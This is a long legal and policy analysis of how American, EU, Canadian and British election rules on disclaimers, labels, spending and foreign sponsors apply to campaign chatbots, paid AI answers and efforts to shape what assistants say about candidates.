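ChatGPT did not accept political ads in 2026, so campaigns worked on the web pages that assistants use. Run for Something Action Fund, a progressive group that recruits young candidates, launched a tool called CampSight in June. It reports chatbots' answers about a candidate and suggests changes to the candidate's website and to entries on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of elections. It has also recommended posting on the discussion site Reddit.

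Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, is the best-documented example of a candidate trying to change a chatbot's answers. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (Straits Times, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that a chatbot first recommended his primary opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses, which was also his theme. After Lloyd added a question-and-answer page to his website, the chatbot recommended him.

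This is one candidate's before-and-after comparison. Chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, so a fair test would repeat the question many times and include a candidate who had changed nothing. Caucus AI, a research company that tracks what chatbots say about candidates, has stronger evidence that edits reach chatbots' answers. It added material to Wikipedia and found it in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes later. That experiment measured how quickly new text appears, not whether it changes a recommendation or a vote.

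People in the field disagree about how much control candidates have over what chatbots say about them. Jordan Haines, who leads the CampSight team, told Marketplace in *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control". Beth Simone Noveck, a Northeastern University professor who studies AI and democracy, told the New York Times that the models change too unpredictably for anyone to control the process easily. Labandibar, who volunteers to make candidates more visible to chatbots, describes another limit in *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers* (2026). She found that ChatGPT's "neutral" comparison for an Ohio congressional seat listed the incumbent's record and then pointed out that the challenger had none, a disadvantage that better web pages may not remove.

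Some of this work simply gives voters facts. When people asked about the election for the Denver area's transit board, chatbots sometimes replied that the position wasn't a real office. One candidate arranged Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race.

Reuters obtained a far more ambitious proposal, which the Texas firm Visigent wrote for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. According to *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, the Reuters story as carried by The Jerusalem Post, Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots and paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite. It would then keep changing the material until the chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform. The campaign didn't respond to Reuters, so it's unclear whether it bought any of this.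 Firms in this business charge from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands for services that include advice and media buying.

Estimates of the audience vary widely. In July, Caucus AI estimated that at least 16 million voters were getting election information from AI. In October, Cameron Hickey, who heads the National Conference on Citizenship, said that about 25 percent of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. That would be about 60 million people.

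### Whom the campaign pays

Online messages count as public communications only if they are "placed or promoted for a fee" on someone else's service. The FEC held back the part about promotion in 2022, according to Nossaman's *New Internet Communications Rules Issued in Time for 2024 Election*, and adopted it in *Technological Modernization* (2024), which took effect on 1 March 2024. Under the eCFR's wording, a message is promoted if someone pays the website, device, application or advertising platform to increase the message's "circulation, prominence, or availability" there.

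An ordinary advertisement in a chat plainly meets this definition. If OpenAI lifted its ban and Smith's committee bought an ad beneath ChatGPT's answers, it would be placing a message on another company's application for a fee, so the ad would need a disclaimer.

The definition very probably covers a paid answer too. Suppose the committee pays an AI company $50,000 to have its assistant recommend Smith's hospital plan whenever users ask about health care. If the committee supplies the recommendation, it has paid to place it. If the company instead shows existing text from Smith's website more often, the committee has paid for prominence.

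Smith's lawyers could object that users sought out the answer by asking the question, much as Senator Hassan's supporters had signed up for her texts. But search engine users also ask for information, and the FEC counted paid search results as advertising in 2006. ClickZ's *FEC Frees All Web Political Communication Except Paid Ads* quoted a draft rule that listed "directed search results" beside banner ads and pop-ups.

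Optimisation probably falls outside the definition because the money goes to a consultant. The FEC made the same distinction for social media influencers. A campaign can pay an influencer to praise its candidate without a disclaimer, but the post needs one if the campaign also pays Instagram to boost it, according to Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023). Lloyd's method didn't involve paying an AI company. A federal candidate who copied him would need a disclaimer on the campaign website, as committees always do, but not on a chatbot's answer that drew on the site.

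The disclaimer requirement probably covers the paid placements in Visigent's proposal only in part. If Smith's committee buys a sponsored article on a news site, the article is a public communication and needs a disclaimer. ChatGPT may then use the article in an answer without the disclaimer. That answer is probably not covered, because the rule requires a payment to a website or application for prominence "on that website" or application, whereas the committee paid the news site and the message gained prominence in ChatGPT.

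In commercial advertising, the "sponsored" label on paid material can already disappear when an assistant turns that material into a recommendation. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the IPA, the British advertising industry's professional body, describes articles that TIME magazine writes for AI systems to read, some containing information that brands have paid to include. Perplexity has reportedly blocked TIME's sponsored content from influencing its models.

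The committee must still report the consultant's fee. Visigent's chief executive declined to name the firm's six political clients. If any are federal committees that paid it directly, their FEC reports should list Visigent as a payee, but they wouldn't show which pages the firm wrote or which answers changed.

An outside group that pays for this work has to be more careful. A super PAC that hired a consultant to rewrite Smith's own website would be making an in-kind contribution to her campaign, which super PACs may not do. Giving her staff free reports on what chatbots say about her would also be an in-kind contribution. Unlike chatbot transcripts, this kind of monitoring has a market price, because several firms sell it.

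### When the assistant writes the advertisement

In all these cases, somebody wrote the text in advance, but advertising tools now produce the wording during the conversation. Froggatt (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads*, examined 35,892 American ad items from August and found that Google combined the advertiser's existing phrases into a new headline for almost every conversation. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published in November, allow the company to write or rewrite an ad to suit the user's chat. The terms also define a "Business Agent", a sponsored chatbot that represents an advertiser. OpenAI was testing ads that open a chat with such an agent in July, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* (2026).

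No campaign may currently use these tools for politics. Besides the ban on political ads, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids anyone to build a public-facing campaign chatbot with its services. But a company with looser rules might sell Smith's committee a sponsored answer. The committee would supply her policy papers, and the assistant would write a different pitch for each user.

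For campaign finance purposes, the communication belongs to the committee, even if nobody there sees the words. The FEC's rule requires a disclaimer to identify whoever "pays to place" the message, regardless of who wrote it. Similarly, OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026) make commercial advertisers solely responsible for AI-generated material and for any disclaimer the law requires. The AI company would be an ordinary supplier as long as it charged Smith its usual price.

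Differences between the answers users receive matter less here than differences between text messages do, because the rule for paid online messages has no 500-message minimum. If the committee has bought answers for everyone who asks about health care, it has only a weak argument that an answer written for one person isn't advertising to the general public.

An outside group would have a harder time, because some of its legal duties depend on what the assistant says. A trade association might pay the assistant to discuss Smith's tax plan without mentioning the election. If a user says he is undecided and the assistant urges him to vote for Smith, the association has paid for express advocacy. It must then provide a disclaimer, and perhaps file a report, for a sentence it didn't write, so it would be safest to attach a disclaimer to every answer.

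Paying for placement would also make coordination with a candidate riskier. If a super PAC paid to move a bot like Dean.Bot from its own website into a general assistant, the bot would become a public communication. If the candidate helped with the bot and it urged people to vote for him, its cost would be an illegal contribution.

A sponsor may shorten its disclaimer if space or character limits mean the full version would take up more than 25 percent of the message (State and Federal Communications, 2022). The FEC's *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022) describes shortened versions as using "alternative technological means", which could be a link. The FEC's sample wording has 48 characters, so it would exceed a quarter of any message shorter than 192 characters. A 30-character headline would therefore qualify for the shortened version. A chatbot's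 answer has no fixed length, so a sponsor would struggle to argue that the full wording didn't fit.

Suppose Smith's committee has paid for two sentences in a 300-word answer. A disclaimer at the top would make the whole answer look like an advertisement, while one at the bottom wouldn't show which sentences were paid for. The clearest solution would be to mark off the two sentences and put the disclaimer beside them. OpenAI's current rules avoid the problem by requiring ads to look distinct from ChatGPT's replies.

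Smith's committee might not control the placement. OpenAI reserves the right to decide how ads are labelled and presented, and its tools can rewrite the advertiser's text unless the advertiser switches them off. Google's method is more reliable because, for most formats, Google generates the "Paid for by" line from the advertiser's verified details, though it warns that this line doesn't replace disclosures required by law.

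Users may also ask questions about an ad, and whether the answers need a disclaimer probably depends on whether the campaign paid for them. OpenAI lets users share an ad with ChatGPT and ask about it. If a user did this with an ad for Smith and asked whether her figures were right, the reply would probably need no disclaimer, because the campaign would have paid for the ad but not for the reply. If the user asked a sponsored agent instead, the campaign would have paid for the whole conversation, and the safest course would be to keep the disclaimer on screen throughout.

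## The European Union's political advertising regulation applied to chatbots

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), or TTPA, covers messages in any medium, whereas American law treats a campaign's chatbot differently depending on whether it talks by text, by phone or on a website. Under the TTPA, whether a chatbot's messages carry a label depends mostly on whether somebody paid an outside firm to deliver them.

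The TTPA has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires labels and public information on paid political advertising, and it restricts the use of personal data to decide who sees it. National law still governs donations and spending limits, so the TTPA doesn't settle whether a free chatbot is an illegal gift to a party. It also has no coordination test, so an outside group's advertisement is political whether or not the candidate knew about it.

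### What counts as political advertising

Article 3 defines political advertising as the "preparation, placement, promotion, publication, delivery or dissemination, by any means, of a message". A firm that only writes a chatbot's instructions can therefore be involved in political advertising before any voter uses the chatbot. The work must normally be a paid service, what the TTPA calls in-house activity (work an organisation does with its own staff or members), or part of a series of linked advertisements under a contract. So unpaid work can meet the definition, but most of the duties apply only to paid services.

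The definition depends on who is behind the message. Parties, candidates, elected officials, members of governments and organisations set up solely to influence a vote are "political actors". Any message they send is political advertising, even if it doesn't mention an election, unless it is purely private or purely commercial. If a party's chatbot tells a voter where her polling station is, that reply is political advertising, although the same information from the election authority is exempt.

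A message from anyone else counts only if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law or regulation, meaning that it must be both capable of having that effect and intended to have it. This can cover ordinary businesses. The European Commission's *Riktlinjer för att stödja genomförandet av förordning (EU) 2024/900* (2025), the Swedish edition of guidelines published on 8 October 2025, gives the example of a transport company. While parliament is debating a change to motorway rules, the company advertises how much its customers would save if the change were made. The advertisement is political even though the company's motive is commercial. The regulation has no direct equivalent of the FEC's commercial-purpose rule.

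The TTPA excludes several kinds of message:

- official information about how to vote, and official appeals to take part;
- factual information from public authorities that isn't designed to influence a vote or a law;
- airtime or poster space that the law gives candidates free and on equal terms;
- opinions that people express in a personal capacity, unless someone pays them to;
- editorial content for which a publisher takes responsibility, unless a third party pays for it.

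A voter who copies a chatbot's arguments into her own social media post is therefore not advertising, as long as nobody paid her.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the TTPA authoritatively. The guidelines mention bots in passing, as a tool for spreading coordinated social media posts. None of the 50 worked examples in the chapters on who and what the TTPA covers involves a chatbot, an AI-written message or a voting-advice tool. The TTPA mentions artificial intelligence only in its targeting rules, which require an advertiser to disclose whether AI helped decide who saw an advertisement. The TTPA doesn't require the advertiser to disclose that AI wrote the advertisement.

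### Does the TTPA cover chatbots?

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) says in passing that the regulation "does not govern AI chatbots", but gives no argument for this. The regulation's phrase "by any means" is hard to reconcile with a general exemption for chatbots, so the claim has to be tested against each of the five situations.

If a Dutch party writes a chatbot's instructions and runs the bot on its own website, using a model it has downloaded, the replies are political advertising because the party is a political actor. But the labelling rules apply only to services, and the party has done the work itself, so the replies need no label. The same would be true if volunteers had built the bot, because the European Commission does not regard volunteer work as a service.

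The case becomes harder if the party hires a firm. The Commission gives the example of a party that pays a public relations agency to prepare an advertisement, which the party then posts on its own social media account. The agency must keep records, but the post needs no label because the party published it. That reasoning depends on writing and publishing being separate steps. A chatbot writes each reply as it sends it, so the same firm may be doing both. If the firm hands over finished software and the party operates it, the party is probably the publisher. If the firm runs the conversations on its own servers and phone numbers, it is delivering the party's messages for a fee, and the natural reading is that it must label them.

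The same distinction applies to texts and calls. According to the TTPA's preamble, the transparency rules do not cover electronic messages or phone calls "provided that no political advertising service is involved". A party would therefore need a label for a texting bot run by a hired vendor, but not for one run by its own staff. The number of similar messages, which is important under the FEC's rules, makes no difference.

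An outside group formed solely to influence an election is a political actor, so everything its chatbot writes is political advertising. A trade association or charity usually isn't a political actor, and its chatbot's messages count only if they are designed to influence a vote or a law. Under Article 8, authorities judge this from all the features of a message, including its sponsor, timing, audience and objective. The instructions given to a chatbot would be strong evidence of its objective, whereas the FEC does not consider such instructions when it tests for express advocacy.

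If Dean.Bot had supported a French candidate, it would have been political advertising under the regulation. Its developer, Delphi, would have been at least a paid preparer. Whether visitors had to be shown a label would have depended on whether Delphi also delivered the replies or the group published them on its own site.

Paid placement is the clearest case. The TTPA's preamble names sponsored search results, promotion in rankings and endorsements worked into other content as forms of political advertising. An AI company that accepted €50,000 to have its assistant recommend a party's housing plan would be a publisher and would have to label the recommendation. The same would be true if it accepted free travel or a discount instead of cash.

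A consultant who rewrites a party's web pages so that AI assistants describe the party favourably is probably providing a political advertising service too, since the Commission lists copywriters and political consultants among those who prepare advertisements. Neither the website nor the assistant's answer needs a label, because the party publishes the pages itself and the AI company receives nothing for using them. But the consultant would have to keep records of the client, the work and the invoices for seven years. Journalists, approved researchers, election observers and rival parties can ask for those records, and the consultant must normally answer within a month. In the United States, Visigent's chief executive could decline to name the firm's political clients.

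Suppose an AI company instructs its assistant, shortly before a German election, to speak well of one party. If the company does this to win votes, the assistant's favourable answers are political advertising produced in-house. The company has no duty to label them, because under the regulation's preamble in-house work matters only for the targeting rules. Those rules might apply if the assistant used personal data to decide which users to persuade.

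An authority would also have to prove that the company designed the answers to influence the vote. Under the preamble, this can't be inferred from a message's effects alone, so research showing that an assistant's answers shifted votes towards one party would need other evidence to support it, such as the instruction itself. The company might claim the exclusion for editorial content, but it would then have to accept editorial responsibility for what its assistant writes. Grok's remarks about South Africa would probably fall outside the definition, since they had no clear link to a European vote or law.

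A user who asks an assistant which party suits her may well follow its answer. According to the Commission, however, a message that could influence voting but was not designed to do so is political advertising only if it comes from or on behalf of a political actor. An assistant that leans towards one party because of its training data is therefore outside the TTPA, however strongly it leans.

An assistant that reminds users to vote could be closer to political advertising than one that recommends a party when asked. The Commission treats a private campaign to raise turnout as political advertising because it aims to affect voting behaviour, and only official sources are exempt.

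Rauchfleisch and Jungherr are thus right about most conversations with general assistants, which fall outside the TTPA's transparency rules, but their sentence is too broad as a statement about all chatbots. Their own experiment used a bot that argued for a policy and appeared to come from a campaign promoting it. If a campaign hired a firm to run that bot in France while parliament was debating the policy, the firm would very probably have to label it.

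A member state might not be able to require parties to label the chatbots they run themselves. Article 4 forbids national transparency rules on political advertising that diverge from the TTPA, and according to the preamble this includes stricter rules. The definition of political advertising expressly includes in-house publishing, which weakens any argument that the EU has not harmonised the rules on it.

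### Labelling a conversation

Suppose the Dutch party pays a firm €80,000 to text 40,000 voters and run the chatbot that answers those who reply, and 6,000 do. The TTPA assigns duties based on what each participant does.

| Participant | Likely role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| The party | Sponsor | Declare that the job is political and supply accurate details about itself and its funds |
| The firm that runs the conversations | Service provider and publisher | Label the messages, publish a notice, keep records and take complaints |
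| A consultant paid to write the bot's instructions | Service provider | Keep records and pass information to the firm |
| The AI company whose model the firm rents | Uncertain, probably ancillary | None if ancillary |
| The phone network | Probably ancillary | None |

An ancillary service, such as printing or catering, supports the advertising without directly influencing its content or controlling its delivery. A language model doesn't fit this description easily, because it writes the text the voter reads. But the Commission also considers whether a supplier offers general services, follows the customer's instructions and actually knows that it is helping to make political advertising. A company that rents out a general-purpose model will often know nothing about the campaign. A company that offered parties a model tuned to win over undecided voters would have a much weaker claim to be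 ancillary.

The firm that runs the chat must attach a label identifying the message as a political advertisement and naming the sponsor, anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and the election concerned. The label must also disclose whether the advertisement was targeted and contain or point to a transparency notice. The notice must give the sponsor's contact details, the campaign dates, and the money received, including whether it came from public or private sources and from inside or outside the EU. It must also explain how to complain and, where technically feasible, report how many people saw or engaged with the advertisement.

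Article 11 requires a label on "each political advertisement", which the European Union defines only as an instance of political advertising. That instance could be a single reply, a whole conversation or the chatbot itself. The choice makes little difference to the notice, because the European Commission accepts one notice for all the different items in a campaign if the information in it would be the same. The Commission also lets a publisher give the campaign's total cost when nobody priced the items separately. All 6,000 conversations could therefore share one web page for the notice, even if no two were the same.

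The choice matters more for the label. On a website, a banner that stays above the chat would cover every reply. In a text thread, a label in the opening message is unlikely to be enough, because the TTPA requires labels to be prominent and to stay in place when someone passes the advertisement on. If a voter forwards the bot's argument about hospital closures to her sister, the sister won't see that label. The firm would be safest putting a short label and a link in every message. The Commission's rules on the format of labels allow links in digital media, but the label could be longer than some of the replies.

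Anyone could calculate from the notice that the party spent €2 per voter texted, or about €13 per conversation. Voters in Wisconsin had no such figure for the bot that texted them before their court election. The notice would also identify who was paying, but it would not include the bot's instructions or any of its arguments.

If the firm can't complete or correct missing information without undue delay, it must take the advertisement down, which for a chatbot presumably means switching it off.

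### Sponsors from outside the EU

Under Article 5, in the three months before an election or referendum, firms may provide political advertising services relating to that vote only to certain sponsors. These are EU citizens, non-EU citizens who live permanently in the EU and have the right to vote in that election, and organisations established in the EU that no non-EU person or company ultimately controls. During that period, neither an American company nor its Irish subsidiary could buy a favourable answer about the vote in a European assistant. For a snap election, the restriction starts when the authorities announce the date. Member states may set stricter rules.

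The restriction on foreign sponsors does not apply to foreign suppliers. A Texan vendor may sell a chatbot to a Spanish party a week before the vote, although it must appoint a legal representative in the EU. Sponsors declare their own status, and suppliers must challenge a declaration only if it is obviously wrong.

Article 5 wouldn't stop a foreign AI company from steering its own assistant, because it restricts the sale of services and a company that edits its own system prompt hasn't bought one. xAI could tell Grok to praise one candidate throughout a French campaign without breaching Article 5. American law is somewhat stricter, since its ban on foreign spending would cover an outright endorsement.

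### Meta and Google leave the market

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the TTPA took full effect. It complained that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale and that dependable information about local elections was lacking. Meta announced its own withdrawal in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. *New EU rules on online political advertising come into force* (Bortoletto, 2025) reports that politicians were also unhappy with the rules, for different reasons.

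The TTPA allows companies to refuse political advertisements, which the European Commission calls a commercial choice. The Commission adds that a company that refuses them must still ask its advertisers whether their advertisements are political. OpenAI bans political advertisements, but it would also have to ask advertisers this if it sold advertising in ChatGPT to European customers.

European parties can therefore no longer buy election advertisements on Google or Meta, including beside Google's AI-written summaries. They can still post on their own accounts and run their own chatbots without labelling either. Nobody has measured how much campaigning has moved to these accounts and chatbots, but losing their main advertising channels gives parties a stronger reason to spend money on their own chatbots.

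### Who enforces the rules

Each member state appoints authorities to supervise the TTPA, while data protection authorities oversee targeting. Fines for breaching the labelling and sponsor rules can reach 6 percent of an organisation's annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. Member states had until 10 January 2026 to notify the Commission of their penalties. They must also report each year on the penalties they impose, which should eventually show whether anyone has applied the rules to a chatbot.

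The authority in the country where a supplier is established has jurisdiction, even if the voters live elsewhere. If an Irish-based company ran an unlabelled chatbot for a Polish party, the Polish authority would refer the matter to the Irish authority, which would have up to a month to assess it. A voter can also complain directly to the publisher. In the last month before a vote, large publishers must deal with a sufficiently detailed complaint within 48 hours, but small and medium-sized firms need only make their best efforts to do so. Many chatbot vendors are start-ups, so a complaint made on the Thursday before a Sunday election might not be answered until after the votes are counted.

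General assistants can also fall under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026). It is the first language model with that status. The Act requires such services to assess and reduce serious risks to elections, whether or not anyone has paid for an answer. This may give the Commission some power over a steered or biased assistant that the TTPA's labelling rules do not reach. If ChatGPT ever sold political advertisements in the EU, its new status would also require OpenAI to list them in a public archive.

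On the other hand, classification as a search engine may make it easier for OpenAI to argue that ordinary ChatGPT answers aren't a political advertising service. Search engines are a kind of online intermediary, and the TTPA exempts intermediaries that receive no payment for the specific message. According to the Commission's guidelines, a monthly subscription doesn't count as such a payment.

### The AI Act's entry on influencing votes

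The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one (Annex III, point 8(b)). This applies regardless of payment or who the publisher is. A party that built and ran its own persuasive chatbot would therefore be covered even where the TTPA required no label. Point 8(b) does not cover lawmaking, so a charity's bot that argued for a bill would fall outside it, although the TTPA might apply.

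The entry exempts systems whose output voters do not see directly, such as tools that help a campaign with organisation or logistics. This covers software that plans canvassing routes or sorts donor lists, but clearly not a bot that texts voters. A program that drafts leaflets for staff to edit is harder to classify, because voters never use the program but may read sentences it wrote.

The AI Act puts most of the duties on the provider, normally the company that develops a system and puts its name on it. Under Article 25, someone who gives an existing general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. A campaign that rents a general-purpose model and instructs it to win over undecided voters could thus take on duties that the model's developer does not have. The campaign would have to manage risks, document the system, make sure it keeps logs and allows human oversight,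 and register it in an EU database. Article 50 also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but none of these duties would require the campaign to show voters who paid.

Point 8(b) fits less well when a company steers its own chatbot, because the AI Act determines a system's purpose largely from what its provider states in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company that openly sold an assistant for winning votes would be covered. But if a company hid a line about a candidate in the system prompt of a general assistant, it would not have stated that it meant to influence votes, and an authority would have to argue that the hidden instruction revealed that purpose.

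The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the EU adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, so they will not yet apply during the French presidential election in spring 2027.

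## Canada's placement-cost test and the United Kingdom's digital imprint

Canada's labelling rules, like the European Union's, depend on payment, but in Canada only payment for space or access to an audience counts. The United Kingdom requires campaigners to put their names on some material that nobody paid to place. A party that runs a chatbot on its own website must therefore identify itself in the United Kingdom but not in Canada, although both countries count the cost of the software towards the party's spending limit.

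### When online content is advertising in Canada

During an election period, Canadian law counts a message as election advertising if it advertises for or against a party or candidate and reaches the public "by any means". Read literally, this could cover a chatbot and perhaps a supporter's Facebook post. Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, reads it more narrowly online, treating internet content as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a placement cost, meaning a charge for advertising space or for access to an audience.

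The test is Elections Canada's own interpretation and doesn't apply to television or radio. Law professor Michael Pal explained it to a House of Commons committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, and urged caution about restricting people's ability to share information organically. Unlike in the United States, paying an influencer counts as a placement cost, because Elections Canada considers that a party buys access to an audience when it pays someone to post to their followers.

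An advertisement must carry a tagline naming whoever authorised it, and large online platforms must keep a copy in a public registry. The Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2000) sets the threshold for large platforms at an average of 3 million Canadian visits a month for a mainly English platform and 1 million for a mainly French one. The registry covers only paid advertising, as the law firm Cassels noted in *Elections Canada Releases Guidance on New Digital Registry Requirements* (2019).

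A chatbot on a party's own website has no placement cost, because the party hasn't bought space from anyone. The same is true of a bot that texts or emails the party's own list of voters. Neither needs a tagline, and no registry will hold a copy of their messages.

If the party instead paid an AI company to have its assistant recommend the party's housing plan, the payment would be a placement cost. The words "would normally have" extend the rule to an AI company that usually sells such recommendations but gives one free to a party it likes. They probably don't cover a company that steers its assistant towards a party but has never sold space in its answers.

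### What the party must count as an expense

A campaign's chatbot is still subject to spending limits even if the advertising rules don't cover it. Elections Canada's handbook tells campaigns to report what they spend on designing, building and distributing their online material for an election period, whether or not it counts as advertising. Hause Lin, who led the *Nature* experiments on chatbots and voters, quotes the passage in *Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy brief for the Mila AI institute in Quebec.

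Suppose a Canadian party builds a chatbot for its own website in a year with a scheduled October election. It pays a developer $90,000 in March and opens the chatbot to the public in early May. Hosting and supervision cost $1,000 a week, and an AI company charges the party 50 cents per conversation. The election campaign begins on 9 September, and voting is on 15 October. The chatbot has 30,000 users by 8 September and another 100,000 during the campaign.

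| Cost (Canadian dollars) | Amount | Does it count towards the party's election spending limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Development, paid in March | $90,000 | Yes, probably in full |
| Hosting for 18 weeks before the election period | $18,000 | No |
| 30,000 conversations before the election period | $15,000 | No |
| Hosting for about five weeks of the election period | $5,000 | Yes |
| 100,000 conversations in the election period | $50,000 | Yes |

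The party has spent $178,000, of which $145,000 counts. The debatable item is the $90,000 development cost. Under the *Canada Elections Act*, a cost is an election expense "to the extent" that the party uses what it bought to directly promote or oppose a party, leader or candidate during the election period. The party might therefore argue that only a share of the $90,000 counts. Dividing the cost by weeks would make that share about $19,600, because the chatbot ran for 23 weeks, five of them during the campaign. Dividing it by conversations would make the share about $69,200.

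Lin would count the whole amount. Elections Canada already values websites that existed before the campaign at their development cost or the commercial value of an equivalent, and it counts the full production cost of a television advertisement filmed before the election. Lin's reading is more persuasive than the party's because the party has the whole chatbot available during the campaign, no matter how often it used the chatbot in June.

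The summer costs fall outside the party's cap for the pre-election period, which starts on 30 June in a scheduled election year, because that cap covers only partisan advertising. The Act limits partisan advertising expenses to the costs of producing or transmitting an advertising message. If the party paid a news site $40,000 in August to host the chat window, the chatbot would become partisan advertising. It would need a tagline, and both the fee and the cost of producing the chatbot would count towards the pre-election cap.

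A national party's election spending limit is tens of millions of dollars, so spending $145,000 on a chatbot would hardly affect its plans. A local candidate's limit is in the low six figures, so buying the same chatbot might leave little room under the limit for signs and leaflets.

### Outside groups and partisan activity

Canadian law calls outside groups third parties, and for them it has a second category, partisan activities, that doesn't require a placement cost. Elections Canada's *Political Financing Handbook for Third Parties, Financial Agents and Auditors* (2024), a consultation draft, defines these as activities that promote or oppose a party, candidate or leader, other than by taking a position on an issue. Its examples include door-to-door canvassing, phone calls, emails, texts, websites and unpaid social media posts. An outside group's chatbot easily fits this category, whether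 it texts voters or replies to them on a website.

According to *Advertising during the federal election* (Goulard and Hu, 2021), a group in Canada must register once its regulated expenses, including those for partisan activities, reach $500. A group that paid a firm to text a million voters in support of a candidate would have to report the cost and stay within its spending cap, even if it never spoke to the candidate. In the United States, by contrast, the FEC's Texas opinion lets a group coordinate unlimited paid canvassing with a candidate.

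The summer rules are also stricter for outside groups than for parties, because from 30 June an outside group's cap covers partisan activities as well as advertising. If a party and an allied group each ran the same chatbot on their own websites in July, only the group's costs would count towards a limit.

A group can avoid these rules by arguing about an issue. Suppose its chatbot argues for a carbon tax without naming a party. If the chatbot runs on the group's own website, this isn't a partisan activity in either period. If the group pays a news site to host the same chatbot during the election period, and voters clearly associate the issue with a party or candidate, it becomes election advertising. The placement cost therefore determines both whether the law covers the chatbot and whether it needs a tagline.

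The definition of partisan activity may also cover steering by AI companies, which mostly escapes American law if the assistant avoids express advocacy. A Canadian AI company that instructed its assistant to praise one party would be promoting that party, even if the assistant never mentioned voting. At the generation costs assumed earlier for a steered assistant, the company would reach $500 after about half a million remarks. It could try to claim the exclusion for media activities, as an American company might claim the press exemption.

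### Lin's proposals for paid distribution

Lin wants Elections Canada to issue guidance applying existing rules to chatbots. The brief relies partly on the Canadian experiment in the *Nature* study, held during the 2025 federal election. After a conversation of six to ten minutes, one in 11 participants who talked with a chatbot supporting Mark Carney switched to Carney, and one in 13 who talked with a chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre switched to Poilievre. These were preferences stated in a survey, and nobody checked how the participants voted, though the brief sometimes describes them as switching their votes.

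The proposed guidance would recognise three kinds of payment as placement costs:

- a fee to another website or app for hosting the chatbot;
- a fee to a platform for promoting it or giving it access to users;
- a fee per conversation to an intermediary that supplies the users.

The first two follow easily from the current test because the party is buying space or prominence from someone else. The third is harder because identical invoices could cover different services. A firm that charges the party $2 for each conversation is selling access to an audience if it finds interested voters on its own app, but it is selling labour and software if it contacts people on the party's own phone list. Elections Canada would therefore have to ask who supplied the voters.

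Lin also compares the cost of computing each reply to a placement cost, because the party pays again for every conversation, as it would each time an advertisement was shown. If Elections Canada accepted this, almost any chatbot that runs on a rented model would be advertising, including one on the party's own site. But the 50 cents in the example pays for generating text, and the party would pay it whether the voter arrived through a paid link or typed in the party's address. A party that paid a call centre for each email it answered would have the same kind of cost, and nobody would call its inbox an advertisement. A party that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would also pay for electricity instead of a fee per reply, so under Lin's comparison the same conversation might need a tagline only when the party rented the model.

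The brief makes little use of the idea. Its implementation section accepts that a chatbot on a party's own website, without paid placement, generally won't count as advertising under the current approach. To cover those chatbots, Lin proposes legislation that would presume any interactive AI system run by a party, candidate or regulated outside group to be partisan advocacy during regulated periods. News organisations, private users and academic researchers would be exempt. The brief separately proposes a year-round notice to users and a duty to keep records of a chatbot's instructions.

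The proposal on expenses requires no legislation. Elections Canada would name chatbots in its handbooks and reporting forms and encourage campaigns to list separately what they spend on development, service fees, AI company charges and human supervision. In the example, a reader who saw $50,000 in model charges and knew the usual price could estimate that the chatbot held about 100,000 conversations. American spending reports don't allow such an estimate. The Canadian return would still omit the conversations held before 9 September.

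### What Canada changed in 2026

Parliament amended the election law in 2026 without adopting any of this. The Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) received royal assent on 18 June. Its official summary covers foreign influence, bribery, false information, anonymous contributions and party privacy policies, but does not mention chatbots or placement costs.

One new provision could affect chatbot companies anyway. It bars foreign entities from providing property or services to outside groups for partisan activities, advertising or election surveys, and it bars the groups from using them. A company is a foreign entity if it does no business in Canada, or if influencing Canadian voters is one of its main activities there. An American start-up that sells only campaign chatbots would seem to qualify under either test, but a general AI company with ordinary Canadian customers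 would not. The wording doesn't distinguish sales from gifts, so an outside group that hired the start-up at full price could be breaking the law. The provision doesn't apply to parties, which could still hire the start-up.

The Act also extends the ban on undue foreign influence beyond election periods. A foreign entity may not knowingly incur any expense to directly promote or oppose a party or candidate. The ban could cover an AI company that has no Canadian business and steers its assistant towards a Canadian party. However, it exempts statements that merely encourage people to vote for someone, and the company could argue that its assistant's answers are such statements.

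The Act also bans deceptive images and voices that people are likely to mistake for a real candidate or party leader, with exceptions for parody and satire, according to BetaKit's *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures*. The ban could cover a voice bot like Dean.Bot, although a notice that the voice is artificial would make people less likely to mistake it for the real person. It probably wouldn't cover a bot that only writes, because the bot doesn't imitate anyone's face or voice.

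### The British imprint

Part 6 of the United Kingdom's *Elections Act 2022* (2022) has required imprints on digital campaign material since 1 November 2023. An imprint gives the name and address of the promoter, meaning whoever caused the material to be published, and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter acted. The Act applies the duty in two ways:

- Anyone who pays to publish political material as an advertisement must include an imprint. The main purpose of the material must be to influence support for a party, candidate, elected politician or referendum outcome.
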